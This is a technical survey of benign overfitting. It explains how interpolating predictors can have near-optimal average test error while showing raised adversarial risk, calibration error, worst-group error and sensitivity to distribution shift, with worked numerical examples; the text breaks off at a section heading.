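# Hidden costs of benign overfitting: adversarial error, calibration, subgroups and distribution shift

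## Benign overfitting and what average test error leaves out

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits its training data exactly, wrong labels included, and still predicts new data almost as well as the best possible model. Researchers began studying it around 2017, after experimenters found that large neural networks often behave this way, even though standard textbooks warned against overfitting. Bartlett, Long and colleagues worked out when it happens in a linear model in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019), and much of the later theory starts from their conditions.

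In benign overfitting, a model fits the noise in its training data but still has near-optimal average error on test inputs from the same source. That average can be low even when some of the individual errors are large. The model may fail on inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly, on a small subgroup of the population, or on data from another source. Its confidence scores may also be higher than its accuracy supports. Whether fitting the noise makes these failures worse is a separate question from whether it raises the average error.

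### Interpolation and label noise

Supervised learning uses n training examples, each with an input x (such as the pixels of an image) and a label y, to find a function that predicts y for new inputs. An interpolating predictor, or interpolator, reproduces every training label exactly. Labels usually contain some random error, called label noise, because annotators make mistakes and instruments drift. In classification, the noise level is the share of labels that name the wrong class. An interpolator trained on noisy labels fits the noise as well as the underlying pattern.

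Statisticians long regarded it as a mistake to use an interpolator, a model that fits its training data exactly. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) cites a popular textbook's warning that a model with zero training error will typically generalize poorly. The classical theory behind the warning bounds the gap between training error and test error by a term that grows with the capacity of the model class (roughly, the variety of label patterns it can fit) and shrinks with the number of training examples, n. For a class that can fit any labels, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything useful. With noisy labels, the gap itself is also large, since an interpolator has zero training error and no predictor can push test error below the noise level. A theory that relies on training error and test error being close therefore cannot explain why an interpolator would predict well.

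Some interpolators predict well. Bartlett and colleagues cite an experiment in which standard deep networks fitted an image data set perfectly and kept respectable test accuracy, even after the experimenters had corrupted a significant share of the labels. Belkin and co-workers found the same with kernel machines, which predict by a weighted sum of similarity functions centred on the training examples. Good prediction does not require interpolation, though, and Belkin notes that practitioners rarely train neural networks to exact interpolation. They usually stop when error on held-out data stops falling. Theorems about exact interpolators therefore describe an idealized end point of ordinary training.

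Not every interpolator is benign. The nearest-neighbour rule interpolates because it copies the label of the closest training example, including any noise. In *Deep learning*, a survey of the theory, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) note that this rule's error generally stays above the optimum, at up to twice the optimal level, however much data it has. They contrast it with a smoothing method that averages labels over a neighbourhood but gives a training example unlimited weight as the input approaches it. This method also interpolates, but with a suitable neighbourhood size it learns smooth functions at the best possible rate. Its predictions consist of a smooth average plus a narrow spike at each training point. The spikes make it fit the training labels exactly, but they take up so little room that a random test input almost never lands on one, so the smooth average determines nearly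 all test predictions.

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin find this kind of split, a simple component plus a spiky one, in all the benign cases they review. Belkin gives a simpler picture for classification, in which a small basin surrounds each wrongly labelled example. Inside the basin, an interpolating classifier disagrees with the best possible one. If the classifier approaches the optimum as n grows, the total probability of the basins goes to zero, yet every input still has a basin close to it.

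### Excess risk as a weighted sum of errors

The split is exact in linear regression. Suppose y = x·w + ε, where x is the input, w is the vector of true weights, x·w is the sum of the input's coordinates, each multiplied by its weight, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The model is overparameterized if it has more weights than training examples. Infinitely many weight vectors then fit the data perfectly, and the result depends on which one the training method finds.

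Theorists usually study the minimum-norm interpolator, the vector with the smallest Euclidean length among all those that fit. It is ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, where the rows of X are the training inputs and y now stands for the list of training labels. Gradient descent on squared error, started from zero, converges to this vector because each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weights, and the shortest interpolating vector is the only one that is such a combination. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on squared weight length, gives the same vector in the limit as its ridge parameter (the strength of the penalty) goes to zero.

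Excess risk, also known as standard risk, is the average squared error on fresh examples minus that of the true weights:

R(ŵ) = E(y − x·ŵ)² − E(y − x·w)²

Here E denotes the average over test examples. Let d = ŵ − w be the error in the weights. Then y − x·ŵ equals ε − x·d, and its square is ε² − 2ε(x·d) + (x·d)². The first term cancels against the error of the true weights. The middle term averages to zero, because the noise in a fresh example has nothing to do with its input or with the fitted weights. That leaves E(x·d)². Now choose coordinate axes along which the inputs, taken to have mean zero, are uncorrelated, and write λᵢ for the variance of the inputs in direction i. The cross terms drop out:

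R(ŵ) = λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + … = Σ λᵢdᵢ²

Most of what follows relies on this weighting identity. An error in a weight adds to average test error in proportion to how much the inputs vary in that weight's direction. Where the variance is tiny, even a badly wrong weight noticeably changes few predictions.

### The conditions for benign overfitting

An interpolator has to put the label noise somewhere in its weights. By the identity, the harmless place is a set of low-variance directions. Bartlett and colleagues turned this idea into a condition on the variances alone. Order them from largest to smallest and cut the list after the first k. The first k are the signal directions and the rest are the tail directions. Two effective ranks describe the tail:

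r_k = (sum of tail variances) / (largest tail variance)

R_k = (sum of tail variances)² / (sum of squared tail variances)

Both equal the plain number of tail directions when all the tail variances are the same, and both fall when a few directions dominate. The cut comes at the smallest k for which r_k exceeds a fixed multiple of n. If that k is a small enough fraction of n, the noise adds to the excess risk, up to constant factors above and below,

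σ² (k/n + n/R_k)

The term k/n is the usual error from estimating k weights from n examples. The term n/R_k is the error from spreading n noise values over the tail, and it is small only if the tail has many more effective directions than there are examples. If no suitable cut exists, the excess risk stays above a fixed multiple of the noise variance. Overfitting in this setting is benign when, as n grows, k/n and n/R_k tend to zero and the total variance divided by the largest single variance becomes small compared with n. The last condition is needed because a tail with too much total variance would distort the estimated signal weights.

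The conditions exclude some natural cases. With exactly as many weights as examples and equal variance in all directions, there is essentially no tail, and Bartlett and colleagues show that the interpolator's excess risk does not vanish. In infinitely many dimensions with a fixed input distribution, overfitting is benign only if the variances fall at almost exactly one rate. If the i-th variance is proportional to 1/(i^α ln^β(i+1)), this requires α = 1 and β greater than 1. The condition is much less restrictive in a finite space whose dimension grows faster than n. There, overfitting is benign with variances that fall exponentially, provided that every direction also has a little extra variance whose total is small compared with n but not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues regard the finite case as the generic one.

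The proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes that the inputs are independent coordinates, stretched and rotated, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Very wide neural networks behave almost like models that are linear in their parameters, but the features of those linear models are not independent in this way, and Bartlett and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to such networks. *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (Tsigler and Bartlett, 2020) removes the independence assumption from its main upper bound, but adds a condition on how evenly the tail parts of the examples spread out. It also describes more precisely what happens to the signal. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) extends benign overfitting to interpolators that minimize a range of other norms, on data that need not be Gaussian, and shows that it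 can fail when the norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

### The spike example

Numbers make the mechanism easier to follow. The spike example has:

- n = 1,000 training examples, with noise variance 1
- k = 10 signal directions, each with variance 1
- p = 100,000 tail directions, each with variance 0.001
- true weights of total length 1, all in the signal directions

The tail variances are equal, so both effective ranks of the tail are 100,000, which is 100 times n. Tsigler and Bartlett treat this kind of problem as a special case. Their bounds hold only up to unspecified constants, but the case is simple enough to estimate directly.

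Take the tail part of one training input. Its squared length is about 100,000 × 0.001 = 100. The tail parts of two different inputs are nearly at right angles, with an inner product of typically 0.3. Suppose now that the signal weights leave an error rᵢ at training example i. The model can remove that error by adding rᵢ/100 times the example's own tail part to the weights. This hardly disturbs the other examples, and it adds rᵢ²/100 to the squared length of the weight vector. Finding the shortest interpolator therefore comes down, nearly enough, to choosing signal weights that minimize

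(sum of rᵢ²) + 100 × (squared length of the signal weights)

This is ridge regression on the ten signal directions with a ridge parameter of 100. The penalty arises without anyone setting it and equals the sum of the tail variances. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin call this effect self-induced regularization.

The penalty shrinks the signal weights to about 1,000/1,100, or 91 per cent, of their true size. The missing 9 per cent adds about 0.0083 to the excess risk. Tsigler and Bartlett's simpler expression, the tail variance sum divided by n and then squared, gives 0.01, which is close enough to use from here on. The earlier theorem's bound on the distortion of the signal was much looser. It scales with the square root of the ratio of total variance to n, which is about 0.33 here before constants.

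Noise adds to the test error in two ways. Estimating ten signal weights from 1,000 noisy labels adds k/n = 0.01. The tail weights must then fit the remaining 1,000 errors, which have variance close to 1, and this gives the weights a squared length of about 1,000/100 = 10. By the identity, we multiply this by the tail variance of 0.001, which adds another 0.01, or n/p.

| Directions | Variance of each | Total squared weight error | Contribution to excess risk |
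|---|---|---|---|
| 10 signal | 1 | about 0.02 | about 0.02 (half noise, half shrinkage) |
| 100,000 tail | 0.001 | about 10 | about 0.01 (noise) |

The noise thus adds about 0.02 and the shrinkage about 0.01, so mean squared test error is about 1.03, compared with 1.00 for the true weights and 2.00 for a predictor that always outputs zero. Training error is exactly zero. The predictor again spikes at the training inputs, where the tail part of the prediction is as large as the label noise, around 1. At a fresh input, the tail part is typically around 0.1.

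The tail contains over 99 per cent of the squared error in the weights, but this error accounts for only a third of the excess risk. The imbalance can grow with the sample size. With ten signal directions, p growing as n to the power 5/3, and a tail variance of 1/n, the model matches the spike example at n = 1,000 and satisfies the conditions for benign overfitting as n increases. The excess risk falls towards zero, reaching about 0.0002 at n = 1,000,000. Over the same range, the squared length of the tail weights rises from 10 to about 100, so the weight vector moves further from the true one.

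A large extra ridge penalty helps against the tail noise, but the tail may already penalize the signal too much. Tsigler and Bartlett show that in problems of this shape, with a very large tail and little noise, a negative ridge parameter that cancels part of the tail's penalty can do better than a ridge parameter of zero. The resulting predictor no longer interpolates.

### Other weightings of the same errors

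After training, d is fixed, so an adversary, a shifted distribution or a subgroup changes only the weight on each dᵢ².

**Adversarial risk** is the average error when someone may move each test input, within a fixed distance α, to wherever the predictor does worst. The distance α is the perturbation budget. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, use the formula

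R_adv(ŵ) = E max (x·ŵ + δ·ŵ − x·w)², with the maximum over all moves δ of length at most α

and average in addition over the training labels and the signs of the true weights. The worst move runs along ŵ itself and changes the prediction by α times the length of ŵ. For example, if a prediction is exactly right, the weights have length 2 and the budget is 0.1, the adversary can cause a squared error of 0.04.

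Hao and Zhang show that adversarial risk lies between R(ŵ) + α²‖ŵ‖² and twice that amount, where ‖ŵ‖ is the length of ŵ. In a tail direction the true weight is zero, so the whole fitted weight is error, and its square is now multiplied by at least λᵢ + α² instead of λᵢ. Low variance therefore no longer keeps the error's contribution small, which is why the tail weights in the spike example matter for adversarial risk. Part of this risk doesn't come from overfitting, since even the true weights have an adversarial risk of α²‖w‖².

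**Target risk** is the excess risk on another distribution than the one that supplied the training data. Under covariate shift the inputs change while the relation of label to input stays the same. The training data then come from the source distribution and the test data from the target distribution. If τᵢ is the variance of the target inputs in direction i, and these directions remain uncorrelated, then

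R_target(ŵ) = Σ τᵢdᵢ²

The effect of a distribution shift depends on which directions gain variance. An error of 0.5 in one weight adds 0.00025 to the expected squared error if the variance in its direction is 0.001, and 0.25 if the target distribution raises that variance to 1. A shift that increases only the signal variances doesn't change how much the tail errors add.

**Worst-group error** belongs to classification. It is the error rate on the subgroup where the classifier f does worst:

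Err_worst(f) = the maximum, over groups g, of P(f(x) ≠ y | x belongs to g)

If a classifier errs on 1 per cent of a group that makes up 95 per cent of the population and on 40 per cent of the rest, its average error is about 3 per cent, but its worst-group error is 40 per cent. The identity applies directly to the regression version of this example, where each group has its own input variances and therefore its own weighted sum. The overall excess risk is the average of these sums, weighted by group size.

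Because no group's sum can be negative, the excess risk within a group is at most the overall excess risk divided by the group's share of the population, provided that the same true weights hold for everyone. In the spike example, this bound is very loose: a group of 1 per cent could have an excess risk of up to 3. But if the group keeps its share while the overall excess risk tends to zero, its own excess risk tends to zero as well. A similar bound holds under covariate shift when no kind of input is more than, say, five times as common in the target as in the source. With enough data, benign overfitting therefore keeps excess risk low for groups with a fixed share of the population and under mild shifts. This guarantee is weak for small samples and very small groups. It can also fail when the distribution shifts in many tail directions at once, because small changes in variance multiply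 into enormous probability ratios. The bound doesn't apply to adversarial attacks, because the altered inputs may be ones that the original distribution never produces.

**Calibration error** is the average gap between the confidence that a classifier reports and the share of its predictions that are right at that confidence:

CE(f) = E |P(prediction correct | reported confidence = c) − c|, averaged over the values of c that occur

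A classifier that reports 95 per cent confidence on each of 1,000 inputs and gets 800 right has a calibration gap of 0.15 on those inputs.

Calibration needs a separate argument because it does not follow from the weighting identity. A linear classifier's decision is the sign of its score x·ŵ, and its confidence is usually computed from the size of that score. Multiplying all the weights by ten changes no decisions, so average error and worst-group error stay the same, but the reported confidence rises everywhere. Low classification error therefore does not determine calibration error. If 10 per cent of labels are flipped in both the training and test data, even the best possible classifier agrees with only 90 per cent of test labels. A classifier that made the same decisions with near-certainty throughout would have a calibration error of about 0.1 and no excess classification error. Whether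 an interpolating classifier is that confident away from its training examples depends on the scale of the scores that training produces.

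## Theorems on adversarial risk that hold for every interpolating predictor

An interpolating classifier reproduces every training label, so it is wrong at every mislabelled training example. If such an example lies within the perturbation budget of a test input of the same true class, an adversary can move the input onto the example and cause an error. This holds for any interpolating classifier, whether it is a neural network, a kernel machine or the nearest-neighbour rule.

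For classifiers, adversarial risk at perturbation budget r is the share of test inputs x for which some point within distance r of x gets a label other than the true label of x. Suppose 1,000 training inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the true label is 0 everywhere, and ten training labels are wrong. A classifier that answers 0 except exactly at those ten examples makes no errors on fresh inputs. With a budget of 0.01, though, each wrong label makes the classifier vulnerable across an interval of width 0.02, and the ten intervals together cover about 18 per cent of the inputs. Adversarial risk is higher than average error here because it also counts the probability near the wrongly labelled points.

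### Dense clusters with a single true class

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned this mechanism into a theorem. They consider K balls of radius r/2 in the input space and assume that

- the balls together hold at least a share c₁ of the inputs, and each ball holds at least c₂/K
- all inputs in the same ball have the same true label

Each training label flips independently with probability η. If the number of training examples n is at least (K/(c₂η)) log(K/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ every interpolating classifier has adversarial risk of at least c₁.

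With that many examples, every ball probably contains a flipped label. Two points in a ball of radius r/2 are at most r apart, so a single flipped label puts every point in the ball within an adversary's reach. For example, suppose 20 balls each hold 4.5 per cent of the inputs and 5 per cent of labels are flipped. About 3,400 examples are then enough to raise the adversarial risk to 90 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence.

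The same work gives an example in which a learner avoids the problem by not interpolating. The inputs are numbers close to integers, and the true class depends on whether the sum of certain binary digits of the nearest integer is odd or even. A learner restricted to rules of this kind cannot fit the flipped labels. With enough data, the rule with the fewest training errors is correct everywhere, even against an adversary whose budget is anything below 1/4. A learner that can use arbitrary unions of intervals can fit every label and still have zero test error. But Sanyal and colleagues prove that every such fit has an adversarial risk of at least 0.1, however small the budget, once the sample is large enough for that budget.

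Adversarial risk can also arise without label noise. Sanyal and colleagues give an example in which every linear classifier that fits the data stays vulnerable even as its test error goes to zero, while a classifier with a more complex boundary is fully robust. The guaranteed adversarial risk is only 0.0005, so the example shows that the effect exists but reveals little about its size.

The assumptions about the balls are hard to verify for real data. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, doubt that the assumptions hold even for standard image datasets. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they found that images from different classes are about as close together as images from the same class. A ball large enough to contain a substantial fraction of one class would therefore probably also contain images from other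 classes.

### A covering argument for any bounded distribution

Paleka and Sanyal prove a version without these assumptions. Let N be the covering number of the inputs, which is the smallest number of balls of radius r/2 that together contain every possible input. If

n ≥ (8N/η) log(2N/δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ every interpolating classifier has adversarial risk of at least 1/4. The inputs must lie in a bounded region, but their distribution within it is arbitrary, and so is the true boundary between the two classes.

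The proof has four steps.

1. One of the two classes contains at least half of the inputs. Call it class 0. With high probability, at least n/4 of the training inputs belong to it.
2. Cover class 0 with N balls and discard every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of the class. There are at most N discarded balls, so together they hold less than half of the class. The remaining balls hold at least half.
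3. A training example from class 0 lands in a given remaining ball and has a flipped label with probability at least η/(2N). All n/4 examples miss that event with probability at most (1 − η/(2N)) to the power n/4. The required sample size makes this less than δ/(2N), so the chance that any of the balls lacks a flipped label is below δ/2.
4. Every input of class 0 in a remaining ball is within r of a flipped example, where the classifier answers 1. These inputs make up at least half of at least half of the distribution, hence 1/4.

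The proof discards sparse balls instead of assuming that every ball is dense, and it works within one true class instead of assuming that each ball is pure.

The bound is loose for evenly distributed inputs. For inputs uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 and 10 per cent label noise, the covering number is 100 and the theorem requires about 79,000 examples for 99 per cent confidence. By a direct count, a test input away from the class boundary has on average 0.002 × n flipped examples within reach, so about 144 examples are enough to bring the expected adversarial risk to 1/4. The theorem's figure is higher because it also covers very uneven distributions.

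### The sample size in high dimensions

The covering number usually grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions d. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem needs about 10⁷⁸⁴ training examples at a budget of 0.2 per pixel. Their estimate is rough. A cube that extends 0.1 in each direction is 0.2 wide, so an exact cover of the full pixel space takes 5⁷⁸⁴ cubes, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. Both numbers far exceed the 50,000 training images on which Sanyal and colleagues had already seen label noise raise adversarial error, so the theorem doesn't cover that case.

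Real images occupy only a small part of pixel space, and the covering number would be smaller if they had only k effective dimensions. Paleka and Sanyal test this idea on earlier CIFAR-10 results. If the theorem explained those results, the sample size needed would be proportional to (1/r)ᵏ/η, so a larger budget r could make up for less label noise η. A network had reached 80 per cent adversarial error with 70 per cent label noise at a budget of 0.001, and with 10 per cent noise at a budget of 0.004. Quadrupling the budget offset a sevenfold fall in noise. Solving 4ᵏ = 7 gives k of about 1.4, which is far too few dimensions for photographs.

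The exponential sample size is sometimes necessary, so a sharper proof would not close the gap. Paleka and Sanyal show this with inputs distributed uniformly on a unit sphere in d dimensions. The true class depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2, and the adversary's budget is any distance below 1/4. Their classifier interpolates 1.01ᵈ examples and is wrong only at the mislabelled training points, yet its adversarial risk tends to zero as d grows. Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly at right angles and so about 1.4 apart, which means that almost every test input is farther than the budget from every training point. At d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, 1.01ᵈ is about 2 × 10¹³. Any theorem that guarantees high adversarial risk at realistic sample sizes therefore needs assumptions about the data or about how the learner interpolates.

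The spike example is similar. The tail parts of its inputs have length 10 and are almost at right angles to each other, so the training input nearest to a test input is typically about 14 away. An adversary with a small budget can't move a test input as far as a mislabelled training point, so if the minimum-norm predictor is vulnerable, the cause must be the length of its weight vector.

Clustered data can make the theorem useful even in high dimensions. Paleka and Sanyal's covering argument works on any part of the input space. If that part holds a share s of the inputs and has covering number N, then (8N/(sη)) log(2N/δ) examples are enough to make the adversarial risk at least s/4. Suppose that 20 per cent of inputs lie in a cube that a single ball can cover, and that 10 per cent of labels flip. About 2,100 examples then guarantee an adversarial risk of at least 5 per cent in any number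 of dimensions. This bound is modest, but it needs no assumption about the other 80 per cent of inputs.

How a learner labels the space between training examples can also raise adversarial risk well above the minimum implied by the neighbour argument. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with inputs that lie on a line within a plane. Some interpolators err only at the mislabelled points, so an adversary with budget r can cause errors only on a stretch of width 2r around each. Another class also errs only at isolated points on the line, but just above the line each error widens into a broad bar, forming a T-shaped region. An adversary can then push any input below the bar up into it, and about 1/η training examples are enough to make a large share of the line vulnerable.

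Paleka and Sanyal suggest that neural networks behave somewhat like the T-shaped classifiers, because training constrains them only where there are data. They conjecture that, for some distribution on the unit cube, a network with one hidden layer of k units will have constant adversarial risk once the sample size reaches a polynomial in k and d, divided by η.

### Random errors, chosen errors and errors on rare inputs

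All these bounds assume that label errors occur at random. An attacker who chose where to put the errors could do more harm, and Paleka and Sanyal ask how much more. Suppose that an attacker places M mislabelled examples anywhere in the input space and thereby exposes a share S of the inputs at budget r. They prove that random flips at rate η expose at least S/2 at budget 2r, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the training set contains

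(2M/(ηS)) (log M + log(1/δ))

examples. The proof again keeps only the balls that hold a reasonable share of the exposed inputs and waits until a random flip has landed in each of them. The logarithm arises for the same reason that collecting a complete set of randomly drawn cards takes more draws than there are cards.

Paleka and Sanyal conclude that uniform label noise is almost as harmful as deliberate poisoning. That is right in orders of magnitude, but the combined factors are large. Suppose 1,000 well-placed label errors expose half of the inputs. The theorem guarantees that random errors expose a quarter of them, at twice the perturbation budget, only when there are about 460,000 examples with 10 per cent noise, or about 46,000 wrong labels.

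Label errors that fall only on rare inputs can add little adversarial risk. Paleka and Sanyal divide the inputs between A common intervals on a line, which together hold half of the probability, and B rare intervals, which hold the other half, with B much larger than A. With a sample size of about A, up to logarithmic factors, every interpolator has at least a constant adversarial risk under uniform label noise. If the same expected number of errors falls only on the rare intervals, some interpolator has an adversarial risk of order A/B. This is because each rare interval holds 1/(2B) of the probability, and the training set is too small for errors to fall in more than a small fraction of these intervals.

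People plausibly mislabel unusual examples more often than typical ones, and in Paleka and Sanyal's network experiments, human annotators' errors did less damage than random label flips. However, the theorem only shows that a nearly robust interpolator exists, and training may find a less robust one.

### Regression and the largest noise value within reach

In regression, every training label is slightly wrong, so an adversary could target any training point within the perturbation budget. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, calculate how much this increases the adversarial risk of the best possible interpolator. By contrast, Hao and Zhang's adversarial formula applies to linear predictors.

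Peng and Yang take inputs from the unit cube in d dimensions, with a probability density that is positive and bounded throughout the cube. Each label is f(x) + ε, where f is the true function and ε is noise with variance σ². The smoothness β of f limits how fast f can change when β is at most 1, and also limits its derivatives when β is larger. Adversarial risk is again the average of the worst squared error within the budget r, measured against f(x) at the original input x. They study the minimax risk, the risk of the best procedure on the true function that is hardest for it.

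Without an adversary, the minimax risk falls at the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)), and some exact interpolators achieve it. With an adversary and no requirement to interpolate, the rate is

r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d))

The term in r is unavoidable because the true function itself changes over a distance r. Now require the predictor to come within a tolerance t of every training label, where t = 0 means exact interpolation. Peng and Yang show that this adds exactly one term to the rate, up to constant factors:

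the average over x of E max (|εᵢ| − t)₊², with the maximum over all training points i within r of x

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero, and the maximum is zero if no training point is within reach.

To prove the lower bound, let the true function be zero, so that each label is pure noise. A predictor that comes within t of the label εᵢ must have absolute value at least |εᵢ| − t at that training point. The adversary moves the test input to the reachable training point with the largest |εᵢ|.

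For the upper bound, Peng and Yang start from a good non-interpolating estimator and change its value only at the training points, just enough to meet the tolerance. They show that a continuous or even smooth predictor can do equally well in the minimax sense if it matches the original estimator outside a small enough neighbourhood of each training point. Making the predictor smooth therefore doesn't remove the extra term.

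#### How close the fit has to be

The size of the extra term depends on the tolerance.

If t is at least a suitable constant times √(log n), the extra term is negligible. The largest of n Gaussian noise values is about σ√(2 log n), so a tolerance this wide covers nearly all the noise, and the true function itself would count as a fit. Peng and Yang call this mild interpolation, although the predictor need not follow the noise at all.

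Suppose t grows as (log n)^a, with 0 < a < 1/2. Even then, for perturbation budgets of at least about n^(−1/d), the adversarial risk of an interpolating predictor cannot fall as fast as any fixed positive power of 1/n.

If t is at most a constant multiple of σ, which includes exact interpolation, the extra term depends on nrᵈ. Up to a constant, this is the average number of training points within distance r of a test input. If nrᵈ tends to zero, the extra term is of order nrᵈ. Once nrᵈ is of order 1, the adversarial risk no longer falls to zero. When nrᵈ exceeds a constant times log n, the risk grows like log(nrᵈ), and a predictor that always outputs zero does better because the true function is bounded.

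These results imply that interpolating predictors tolerate a much smaller adversarial budget than non-interpolating ones. For d = 1 and β = 1, a non-interpolating estimator keeps its standard rate up to a budget of order n^(−1/3), whereas an exact interpolator keeps it only up to n^(−5/3). Ignoring constants, these budgets are 0.1 and 0.00001 at n = 1,000.

#### A one-dimensional count

Suppose that the inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the true function is zero, the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and the budget is 0.0005. Away from the ends of the interval, a test input has on average 2nr = n/1,000 training points within reach. Consider the interpolator that predicts zero except exactly at the training points. Its standard excess risk is zero at every sample size. Its adversarial risk is the expected value of the largest squared noise among the points within reach:

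| Training examples | Average number within reach | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 7.7 |

When training points are sparse, the adversarial risk is roughly the probability that one is nearby, multiplied by the noise variance. When many are nearby, the adversary can choose the one with the largest error, which grows slowly with the number of nearby points. No interpolator can do better on this problem, because they all take the same values at the training points.

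The table also shows why more data can increase adversarial risk, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. Extra examples help an estimator that averages neighbouring labels, because the noise cancels. But an exact interpolator reproduces the noise in each new label, which gives the adversary another point to target. The effect depends on the adversary's budget staying fixed as the sample grows.

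#### Simulations and a data set on cars

Peng and Yang's simulations agree with the count. In their Case 1, the true function is x³ − x, the inputs are uniform between −2 and 2, and the noise variance is 0.5. With 80 training examples, they compared several methods over 100 repetitions and reported median adversarial loss:

| Method | No adversary | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, no interpolation | 0.072 | 0.158 |
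| The same, moved to within 0.3 of every label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Singular-kernel interpolator | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.959 |

The singular-kernel interpolator, a smooth average with a narrow spike at each training point, performs almost as well as the local polynomial without an adversary, but its error is about five times as large with one. Here the adversary can reach two training points, on average, from a test input. Repeating the one-dimensional calculation with two points and a noise variance of 0.5 gives an extra loss of 0.73, which matches the observed increase. The match must be partly luck, because the true function also changes within the adversary's budget, but the spikes at nearby training points account for most of the added loss.

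In Case 2, the true function is x + cos(3x) and the budget is 0.1. As the sample grew from 80 to 300, the local polynomial's adversarial loss fell from 0.191 to 0.121, while the singular-kernel interpolator's loss rose from 1.233 to 2.246.

Peng and Yang also trained a neural network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel economy of cars, using 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. In the version with two inputs, weight and horsepower, they scaled each input to run from 0 to 1 and allowed the adversary to change each by 0.1. Between the 30th and 1,000th passes through the training data, the median test error rose 14 per cent, from 0.595 to 0.681, while the adversarial error rose from 1.313 to 3.042. With all the available inputs, seven by Peng and Yang's count, the relative increase was smaller.

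A change of 0.1 is a tenth of the full range in both weight and horsepower, so some of the adversarial error reflects real differences between cars. This part doesn't depend on training length, so it can't explain the rise. But Peng and Yang report large standard errors for the final figures (1.213 for the adversarial error), and they didn't vary the label noise in this experiment. The result is consistent with the theory but is weaker evidence for it than the simulations.

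#### What the rates imply for neural networks

Peng and Yang conclude that no improvement in architecture can give an interpolating network optimal adversarial robustness. This follows from their theorem when the number of dimensions is fixed, the sample is large enough and the inputs fill the cube. Their corollary for networks also requires the squared training errors to sum to at most a constant times the noise variance, σ². With 1,000 examples and a constant of 1, the average squared training error could be at most σ²/1,000.

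The conclusion, like the covering bound, is weaker in high dimension. The budget at which the risk stops falling is of order n^(−1/d). With 1,000 examples, this is 0.001 in one dimension but about 0.5 in ten, half the width of the cube. Peng and Yang call this a blessing of dimensionality, because training points that are far apart are harder for an adversary to reach. For image-sized inputs, their general bound gives little reason to expect harm from small perturbations, and any such harm would have to come from how a particular method interpolates.

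### The law of robustness and large models

One line of theory seems to favour larger models. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs, so a small L limits how much an adversary can change the output with a perturbation of a given size. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that smoothly interpolating noisy labels takes about d times as many parameters as interpolation alone, where d is the input dimension. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this law of robustness as requiring well over nd parameters to keep the Lipschitz constant bounded, where n is the number of training examples. For 50,000 images with 784 pixels each, nd is about 39 million.

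The law applies to models that depend smoothly on parameters of moderate size, and to input distributions that satisfy isoperimetry, such as a Gaussian in many dimensions. Under these distributions, any function with a small Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant over most inputs, so a single such function is very unlikely to match the noise in n labels. For d-dimensional inputs of length about 1, the probability is roughly exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so one of them can be expected to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². A model with fewer parameters therefore needs a larger Lipschitz constant to interpolate.

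*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the condition on the distribution and assumes only that inputs are bounded. It proves that a network with p parameters needs a Lipschitz constant of order at least √(n/p), a bound that falls as p grows. It also proves a lower bound of order n^(1/d) for interpolators of any size. This second bound holds because n points in a bounded d-dimensional region must include many that are only about n^(−1/d) apart, and independent noise gives such neighbours clearly different labels. If n grows faster than exponentially in d, the Lipschitz constant cannot stay bounded, however many parameters the network has. Peng and Yang find that an interpolator's adversarial risk stops falling when the budget reaches this same distance.

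Under these assumptions, smooth interpolation therefore requires a large model, but size alone doesn't make a model robust. The lower bounds on adversarial risk don't involve the number of parameters, so Paleka and Sanyal's theorem and Peng and Yang's both apply unchanged to a network with far more than nd parameters. Such a network still gives the wrong answer at every mislabelled example it has fitted.

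Smoothness is also a poor guide to adversarial error on new data. More and colleagues compare the average adversarial loss on training examples with that on test examples. An interpolating predictor with Lipschitz constant L has an adversarial training loss of at most (Lr)², because moving an input by r changes the prediction by at most Lr. Its test loss is at least the noise variance σ², so the gap is at least σ² − (Lr)². With σ² = 1, L = 2 and r = 0.1, the training loss is at most 0.04 and the test loss is at least 1. Most of this gap comes from noise in the fresh labels and would exist without an adversary. The gap shows that low adversarial loss on fitted data is poor evidence of robustness, not that smooth interpolation is harmful. More and colleagues note that Bubeck and Sellke regarded the connection between their law and adversarial test error as an open problem.

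A large model class contains very steep interpolators as well as any smooth ones, and the training method determines which one results. Overparameterization in the usual sense may not meet the law's requirement of nd parameters. A linear model on d-dimensional inputs has only d parameters, so it falls short however large d becomes. Its Lipschitz constant is the length of its weight vector, which in the benign regime can grow while the excess risk goes to zero.

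## Adversarial risk of minimum-norm predictors in linear, kernel and two-layer models

Hao and Zhang show that, under benign overfitting, the minimum-norm interpolator's adversarial risk can grow without limit while its excess risk tends to zero. The norm of its weight vector causes this growth, which can therefore occur even if no mislabelled training example is within the adversary's reach.

### Weight length and adversarial risk

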